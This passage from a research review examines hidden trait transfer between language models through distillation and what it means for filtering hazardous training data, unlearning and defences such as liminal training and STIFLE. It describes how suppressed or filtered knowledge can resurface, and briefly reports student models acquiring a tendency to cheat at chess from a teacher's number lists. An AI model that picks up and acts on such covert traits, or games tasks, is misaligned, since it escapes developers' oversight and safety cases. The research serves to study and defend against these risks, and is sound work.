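They then repeatedly shuffled which students counted as controls, to see how many exceedances chance would produce. Among Pythia models that shared neither starting weights nor data order, there were 5,010 exceedances, while 95% of the shuffles gave 586 or fewer. In every row of the table below, the real count was higher than in any of 20,000 shuffles.

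| Teacher and student | Share of students that were exceedances | Median rise among exceedances (points) | Largest rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pythia** | | | |
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| **OLMo** | | | |
| Same model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
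| Same starting weights, different training text | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
| Different starting weights, same training text | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| Both different | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| **Other pairs** | | | |
| Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

The rises are in percentage points of probability, relative to a matched control. The medians include only students that beat every control, so they overstate what a typical student gained. When both properties differed in Pythia, 19% of students beat every control, and only half of those, about one in ten of all students, gained more than 0.8 points. With the same model, almost half of students gained more than 35 points.

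No single shared property was necessary for transfer, but the strong effect appeared only when teacher and student came from the same fully trained model. When two Pythia models started from the same random weights but saw the data in a different order, they ended pre-training with different weights, and the median rise fell from 35.3 to 6.0. In OLMo, sharing the starting weights gave no visible advantage (2.1, against 2.5 when both the starting weights and the training text differed), and sharing the training text seemed to help more. Strong transfer therefore requires shared trained weights, which the theorem also assumes.

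These results come from small models without chatbot training, and the tests mostly covered preferences for animals, with a few for trees and colours. Transfer between different Pythia models was often strongest after long training that also made the student worse at predicting ordinary text, but in OLMo this damage was slight.

### Probabilities between different models

Hidden transfer between different models happened much more easily with logit distillation. Tang and colleagues found that a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including pairs of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models. In 13 of the 30 pairs, the student learned more from the other model than from a teacher made from its own base.

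Much of this transfer probably came from the leak through animal names described earlier, since "bear" has the same meaning in every model. When the researchers removed those names from the teacher's probabilities, almost none of the preference passed from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M, but some still passed between copies of the same model.

Transfer also depended on which model was the teacher. Pythia-160M passed its preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion weights, but acquired little from any of them. To study this, Tang and colleagues went back to number lists and paired saved versions of a model from different stages of its pre-training. The transfer from version $i$ to version $j$ was approximately a product:

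$$T_{ij} \approx a_i\, b_j$$

Here $a_i$ measures how well a version teaches and $b_j$ how well it learns. With a correction for how close together the two versions are in training, the formula explained 95% to 98% of the variation in Pythia. The two abilities developed separately. For example, Pythia-160M at 85,000 training steps was a better teacher than student, and its number lists affected later versions more than the 85,000-step version itself. Weak transfer between two copies of one model therefore does not show that the teacher's data is harmless to other models.

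### Sharing only the output layers

The parts of the network are easier to separate in the digit classifier, because its digit outputs and auxiliary outputs have separate weights. In *Learning Through Noise*, Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) gave different parts of the student network new random weights before training it on noise.

Suppose the last hidden layer turns an image into a list of numbers $z$. The auxiliary outputs are then $Az$ and the digit scores are $Cz$, leaving out constant terms. If teacher and student have the same $A$, training on noise pushes the student towards

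$$A z_{\text{student}} \approx A z_{\text{teacher}}$$

If there are at least as many independent auxiliary outputs as numbers in $z$, this is possible only when $z_{\text{student}} \approx z_{\text{teacher}}$. If the two networks also have the same $C$, and the match carries over from noise to real digits, their digit scores will agree too. This argument doesn't require the hidden layers to start from the same weights.

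The experiments mostly agreed with it. Students with new random hidden layers still learned to recognize digits when they had enough auxiliary outputs. So did students with one layer more or fewer than the teacher, and even a convolutional network, which has a different architecture. New random weights in $A$ severely weakened the transfer. New random weights in $C$ kept the student's accuracy at chance, however many auxiliary outputs it had, because training on noise never changes $C$.

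By the common-ancestor test, this is a new skill passing between networks that shared only their output layers. But students whose first layer was much narrower or wider than the teacher's did badly. When Brockers and colleagues increased the number of kinds of character from 2 to 47, the student's accuracy fell much faster than the teacher's. If the same holds in language models, transferring a large set of facts would require a closer match between teacher and student than transferring a single preference.

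A language model has one output layer for its whole vocabulary, but Brockers and colleagues suggest that number tokens could act as the auxiliary outputs and animal names as the digit outputs. They expect that different hidden layers would not prevent transfer within a model family, because models in the same family often have similar relations between their tokens. They leave open what happens between models with different tokenizers. Their idea might also explain why the same training text helped in OLMo, since models trained on the same text may develop similar relations between numbers and animals, but nobody has tested this.

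### A skill that did not cross

The clearest test of whether a skill can pass between different language models gave a negative result. Dubiński and colleagues trained Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B on the general answers from their letter-counting teacher, a Qwen model. The student got 9.5% of the counting questions right. A control student, trained on answers from the original Qwen model, got 9.3%, and Nemotron without further training got 9.8%. Nemotron could learn the task, since direct training raised its score to 80.9%.

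The change of base may not be the only reason for the failure. The test has equal numbers of questions with each answer from 0 to 10, so a model that always gives the same number scores 9.1%. Nemotron scored barely above that at the start, while the Qwen student started at 27.3% and may have had much more latent skill to recover.

A replication by Feng and colleagues makes this explanation less likely. Their base model, Qwen2.5-7B, got only 10% of such questions right. Students that shared this base with their teacher still did better than controls after training on 11,000 general answers. A low starting score does not by itself prevent transfer, so the different base probably did matter for Nemotron.

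Still, this experiment used only one pair of models, and the student trained only on sampled text. The Llama student needed a million number lists to name cats in a few percent of its answers, and an equally weak effect on counting would be hard to detect after 11,000 examples. Mansurov and colleagues' small student may be an exception. It improved at school science questions without sharing its teacher's weights, but that was a single training run.

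Nobody appears to have tested whether an implanted fact can pass through unrelated text between models with different bases. The closest evidence is the experiment by Prasanna, Tay and Westover, in which using a different base greatly reduced the transfer but did not clearly eliminate it.

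## What the findings mean for filtering hazardous training data

The risk that hidden transfer poses to a filtered model depends on what the filter removed and how closely the model is related to any teacher whose outputs it later trains on.

### What filtering achieves

O'Brien and colleagues tested their biology filter by training language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on the unfiltered data. For the most heavily filtered model, they skipped the classifier and removed every document that the blocklist had flagged, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of pre-training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. For a more lightly filtered model, they used the classifier in the final phase to restore flagged documents that it classified as harmless. Running the classifier took less than 1% as much computation as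 training.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a set of expert-written questions on biology related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered ones did about as well as chance. Filtering did not lower their scores on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing topics. The filtered models resisted this for 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training.

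If hundreds of millions of tokens of the actual material had so little effect, hidden transfer through a dataset of number lists is unlikely to have more. But the models were small, and O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model got half the standard WMDP-Bio questions right. A larger model might learn the missing material faster. The filtered models could also use hazardous information well when the prompt contained it.

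Filtering has had a much smaller effect on hacking. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), after removing cyberattack material from its training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81% of the tasks in Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for the earlier Kimi K3. One reason is that Moonshot removed the material only from the later stages of training. Another, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), is that the model's hacking skill had grown along with its general programming ability, without anyone setting out to teach it.

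Filtering therefore seems to work better on facts that few documents contain than on a skill that grows out of a broad ability. Such facts also seem to be what hidden transfer is least able to restore after filtering. Training on ordinary text from a teacher model has strengthened an existing skill, letter counting, but no experiment has clearly shown that it can transfer a body of facts.

### Independently trained models

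A developer might train a filtered model and later fine-tune it on text from another company's unfiltered model. The two models would have different starting weights and training text, and usually different vocabularies. Between models that differ in these ways, letter counting did not transfer, and a million number lists passed on only a very slight preference for cats. Hazardous content that is readable in the text is a much greater risk here than hidden transfer.

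A disputed case from 2026 may illustrate this. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's model Fable. K3 did well on general tests but much less well at hacking. In results published by NIST, the US standards agency, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the strongest US models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Anthropic's safety classifiers had kept advanced hacking answers out of the data. If so, K3 gained general ability from readable text but did not gain the skill that was withheld. But this explanation rests on an allegation, and a simpler one is that K3 may not have had enough training. K3.1 Pro scored much higher on Moonshot's own test after a great deal more training.

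### The same starting weights with a filtered corpus

A developer might instead train two models from the same random weights, one on the full corpus and one on the filtered corpus. These models share an initialization, but their weights move a long way during pre-training, so they may not end up closely related. In Tang and colleagues' small models, changing only the order of the training text greatly weakened transfer. Removing 8% of the documents changes both the order and the content, so it may weaken transfer too.

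The gradient theorem doesn't guarantee transfer here either, but some is still possible, especially through full probabilities. O'Brien and colleagues have published their filtered and unfiltered models, which have the same architecture, so researchers could start by testing whether a harmless preference for owls transfers from one to the other. If it doesn't, a body of biological facts is unlikely to transfer.

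### Two branches from one checkpoint

The risk is greatest when a developer makes two versions of a model from the same trained checkpoint. For example, one version might learn hazardous biology for use by vetted researchers, while the other goes to the public. If the developer uses the expert version to write ordinary training data for the public one, the conditions are close to those in which letter counting, the random network and the French rule transferred. The developer also has the expert version's probabilities and can generate as much data as it likes.

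Moonshot's two versions of K3.1 Pro may be related in this way. Maier infers that the model has the same base as K3, and the version without the data removal probably does too. The two versions differ by 9.5 percentage points in a skill that both already have, so the closest comparison is letter counting. The expert biology branch would differ from the public branch largely in facts that the public branch had never seen, so the closest comparison there is the test with memorized science answers, which found no clear effect.

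The experiments may overstate the risk because their teachers usually differed from the base model by only a short fine-tuning run, whereas commercial models built from the same base can go through months of separate training. But preferences passed between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, so commercial models can remain similar enough for some transfer.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest a way to avoid having an expert branch. Since a filtered model can use information in its prompt, a company could give the model access to a restricted database in trusted users' sessions. No version of the model would have the hazardous knowledge in its weights, so none could pass it on through unrelated text.

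### Knowledge suppressed after training

A model that went through unlearning may still hold the hazardous knowledge. Deeb and Roger recovered it by retraining on facts of the same kind, and O'Brien and colleagues tested whether unrelated text was enough. They suppressed biology knowledge in an unfiltered model with circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activations on chosen topics. They then fine-tuned the model on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and the protection quickly failed. The same training did not change the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology.

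No teacher with hazardous knowledge was involved, and nobody had selected the training text to undo the safeguard. Fine-tuning in general is therefore a problem for a developer who relies on suppression. Hidden transfer could make the problem worse by passing on a willingness to give harmful answers.

### Distilling a suppressed model

Suppressed knowledge might also pass from a teacher that no longer shows it to a student that never had it. The best evidence on this comes from Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a small model on equal amounts of English and Korean text and treated Korean as the unwanted knowledge. For comparison, they trained another model on the English text alone.

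Researchers first trained a model that knew English and Korean to match an English-only model's probabilities on text in both languages, until there was almost no difference. The bilingual model then behaved as if it had never learned Korean. But when they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned much faster than the English-only one. Matching the English-only model's outputs had hidden the knowledge of Korean without removing it. A developer who finds that a model has learned something hazardous therefore can't rely on this kind of imitation to remove it.

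Lee and colleagues then suppressed Korean in the bilingual model with standard unlearning methods and used the resulting model as the teacher. The student started from new random weights and learned from the teacher's full probabilities on text in both languages. Afterwards it relearned Korean much more slowly than its teacher, and in some cases almost as slowly as the English-only model. They got similar results when the unwanted skill was multiplication and division. One unlearning method worked less well on this arithmetic, probably because it had suppressed the skill less completely in the teacher.

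Most of the teacher's latent knowledge did not transfer, even though the student learned from the teacher's full probabilities on text about the relevant subject. This is reassuring for developers who distil a suppressed model into a new one. However, the teacher and student did not share a base model, so the result does not show what would happen if they did.

Starting from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it by distillation. The student's starting weights were

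$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old weights to discard. Students with a higher $\alpha$ resisted relearning better but took longer to repair. At its strongest, the method matched a model trained on perfectly filtered data with 60% to 80% of the computing. In a more realistic test with Gemma-2-2B and the WMDP questions, it slowed relearning but lowered the score on a general knowledge test by about 4.9%.

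At low $\alpha$, leftover knowledge in the student's own weights explains its faster relearning better than hidden transfer does, even though the student shares much of its teacher's weights. In the first experiment, the bilingual model also relearned quickly, although its English-only teacher had no knowledge of Korean to transfer.

The findings leave open the case where a base model never learned the hazardous material, but a copy of it did, and the developer then suppressed the knowledge in the copy. The copy's task vector contains both the knowledge and the change that suppresses it. These may cancel out when someone asks the copy about biology but not when it writes number lists. A student made from the clean base could then receive some of the knowledge without all of the suppression. The gradient theorem allows this but does not specify how much knowledge would transfer.

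### Copies of one open-weight model

Everyone who downloads an open-weight model starts from the same base. If one user's copy acquires a hazardous skill and later writes ordinary answers to general questions, those answers could in principle strengthen the skill in any other copy trained on them. A filter for dangerous topics would find nothing to remove. The developer cannot recall the model or test all its copies.

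Hidden transfer would be a poor way to spread a dangerous capability, however. Someone who holds the capable weights could share them, and the recipient would get the whole skill. They could also share the information as plain text, which a filtered model can use directly from its prompt. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, every student fell short of its teacher, and the new skill passed only through probabilities, which an ordinary text dataset does not include. Hidden transfer also does not avoid the most expensive step, because the teacher has to learn the hazardous material first. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and questions, which are only a safe substitute for such material, cost more than $200,000 to make.

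Developers who reuse such data without knowing its history have the most to lose. A company might choose a filtered model because it lacks certain knowledge, fine-tune it on a popular dataset generated by another user's copy of that model, and still assume the knowledge is absent. Its safety case (the documented argument that a system's risk is acceptable) may depend on that assumption. Even a partial gain in the filtered knowledge would matter, because nobody would be looking for it. Large developers that train new models on the outputs of their own earlier ones face the same risk, and they also have access to the earlier models' output probabilities.

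How often this happens in practice is unknown. Dubiński and colleagues note that commercial distillation datasets are probably much larger and more varied than theirs and may overlap in meaning with the trait, which could strengthen transfer. But some of their strongest results used attention-only LoRA, which is an unusual setup. For now, there is more evidence for worrying that a dataset will pass on a disposition than that it will pass on a dangerous capability. In their experiments, for example, student models picked up a tendency to cheat at chess by training on a teacher's probabilities for number lists.

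### Changing the teacher or the data

The simplest defence is to use a teacher with a different base model. This needs no extra computing, but it rules out a developer's own larger or more specialized model, which would be the most natural choice of teacher. It has worked well against hidden transfer through sampled text, but not against traits, such as the love of Catholicism, that pass through readable hints.

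Paraphrasing prompts doesn't reliably prevent transfer. Schrodi and colleagues found that it mostly did. But *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the prompts for worked solutions to mathematics problems were paraphrased, students still acquired the teacher's favourite animal in many of the tests. Longer answers may carry more of the signal, and rewording a prompt doesn't change the answer that the student imitates. Having a different model rewrite the answers as well would remove more of the original teacher's choices, but it would cost more and could introduce errors.

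Mixing data from two unrelated teachers also usually suppressed hidden transfer for Schrodi and colleagues, but they tested preferences, and the method requires a second capable teacher. A skill might survive mixing better than a preference if both teachers had it, particularly if their answers contained readable traces of it.

Yanagisawa and colleagues had more success with a change to the training itself. Their method, liminal training, adds a penalty for moving away from the base model's probabilities:

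$$L = L_{\text{data}} + \lambda(t)\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{base}} \,\|\, p_{\text{student}})$$

The weight $\lambda$ stays at 1 for the first pass over the data, then falls steadily to zero. The tests used five models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. The table gives average changes from the base model in percentage points.

| Training | Probability of the animal, number lists | Probability of the animal, mathematics data | Accuracy on school mathematics |
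|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral teacher | 0.03 | −0.17 | 25.2 |
| Animal-loving teacher | 3.0 | 3.32 | 23.0 |
| Animal-loving teacher, with the penalty | 0.2 | 0.85 | 22.2 |

The penalty did little harm on average, but it reduced Llama-3-8B's gain in mathematics from 34.8 points to 27.5. Applying the penalty late in training worked less well than applying it early. Freezing layers, another defence, reduced the preference only partly, and freezing more layers hurt mathematics more.

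Liminal training penalizes a student for copying the teacher's unusual choices. Feng and colleagues instead penalized large changes to the weights, which still allows that copying, so their finding that the penalty strengthened transfer need not conflict with these results. Liminal training should therefore weaken a hidden skill too, but Yanagisawa and colleagues tested it only on animal preferences and a tendency to answer in French. They also let the penalty fall to zero, which gives a student time to learn a weak signal afterward.

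### Keeping records

A developer can also record which model wrote each dataset, which checkpoint that model came from and what its ancestors trained on. These records let the developer apply the common-ancestor test before training, though they do not block anything themselves. The developer can then avoid the riskiest combination, a student trained on the output of a teacher that learned hazardous material after branching off from the student's own base.

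Recording which model generated the data should be easy inside one company, where the information already exists. It is much harder for public datasets, because their creators may not know or disclose which model they used, and people often mix and rewrite data from several sources. A record that names only the product may also fail to show that two models share a checkpoint. The argument for keeping records is strong, but it rests on what is known about shared base models, not on a trial that measured how much contamination records prevent.

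### Looking for an unknown trait

Most detection methods work only if the developer knows which trait to look for. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method without this requirement, called STIFLE. It requires several different datasets from the same teacher. The developer fine-tunes a separate copy of the base model on each dataset and compares the resulting changes in weights, called task vectors. A trait that the teacher puts into every dataset should change the weights by a similar amount each time, while the abilities that the tasks require should vary.

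If $\bar\Delta$ is the average of the task vectors and $S$ is their covariance matrix, which describes how they vary around that average, the method looks in the direction

$$\hat u \propto S^{-1}\bar\Delta$$

For directions that vary independently, this divides the average change along each direction by the variance of that change. Suppose three datasets change the weights by 0.9, 1.2 and 0.9 along the trait's direction and by 1, 5 and 9 along the direction of some ability. The average change is 1 for the trait and 5 for the ability, but the variances are 0.02 and about 10.7, so the trait gets a weight of 50 and the ability a weight of about 0.5.

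Egan and colleagues tested this with animal preferences in Qwen2.5-7B, using ten kinds of task, including number lists, code and news summaries. They estimated the direction from nine tasks and removed it from a student trained on the tenth. In their tests, this suppressed the preference with almost no loss in task performance. Exaggerating the direction made students mention the animal when answering unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France, so someone could discover a trait without knowing what to ask.

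STIFLE suits dispositions better than hazardous knowledge. It might find a hidden skill that appears consistently enough, but it would probably miss a body of facts. In the single-layer calculation earlier, the student recovered only the part of a fact that lay within the directions covered by its data. Different datasets cover different directions, so each would recover different parts, and STIFLE would tend to discard them as variation between tasks. It also returns only one direction, while many independent facts need many directions. Egan and colleagues leave traits that appear only under certain conditions, such as backdoors, to future work.

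SALVE, the method of Hu, Koyejo and Potts that recovers a teacher's prompt from its number lists, needs only one dataset. It still identified the trait when they mixed in unrelated data, as long as the mixture changed the student's behaviour. But SALVE searches for a sentence that explains the data, so a teacher's knowledge of a random network or of a long technical protocol would be much harder to recover than a prompt like "You love cats".

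### Testing the student for the hazard

A developer can test the student directly for hazardous knowledge, without having to identify the signal. This works whether the knowledge came from hidden transfer, a missed document or the revival of suppressed knowledge. But good test questions are harder to write than they seem. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the standard WMDP-Bio test, compared with 25% for guessing. They also trained filtered models on documents containing deliberately false biology, and the scores often rose. They suspect that the documents made the models better at exploiting shortcuts in the questions. A higher score after training on model-written data is therefore not enough to show that hazardous facts have transferred. The developer also needs a control student trained on outputs from a teacher without those facts.

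A low score can miss a partial gain, so the developer should also check whether the student has become easier to teach. Lee and colleagues did this by retraining their models at several learning rates and comparing each model's fastest recovery. For a filtered model, the developer would retrain copies from before and after training on the teacher's data, using a harmless substitute for the hazardous material, and compare how quickly they learn it. O'Brien and colleagues' retraining runs on a model with 6.9 billion weights took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors, which is affordable. Many of the people who fine-tune a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has nearly three trillion weights, could not afford the test.
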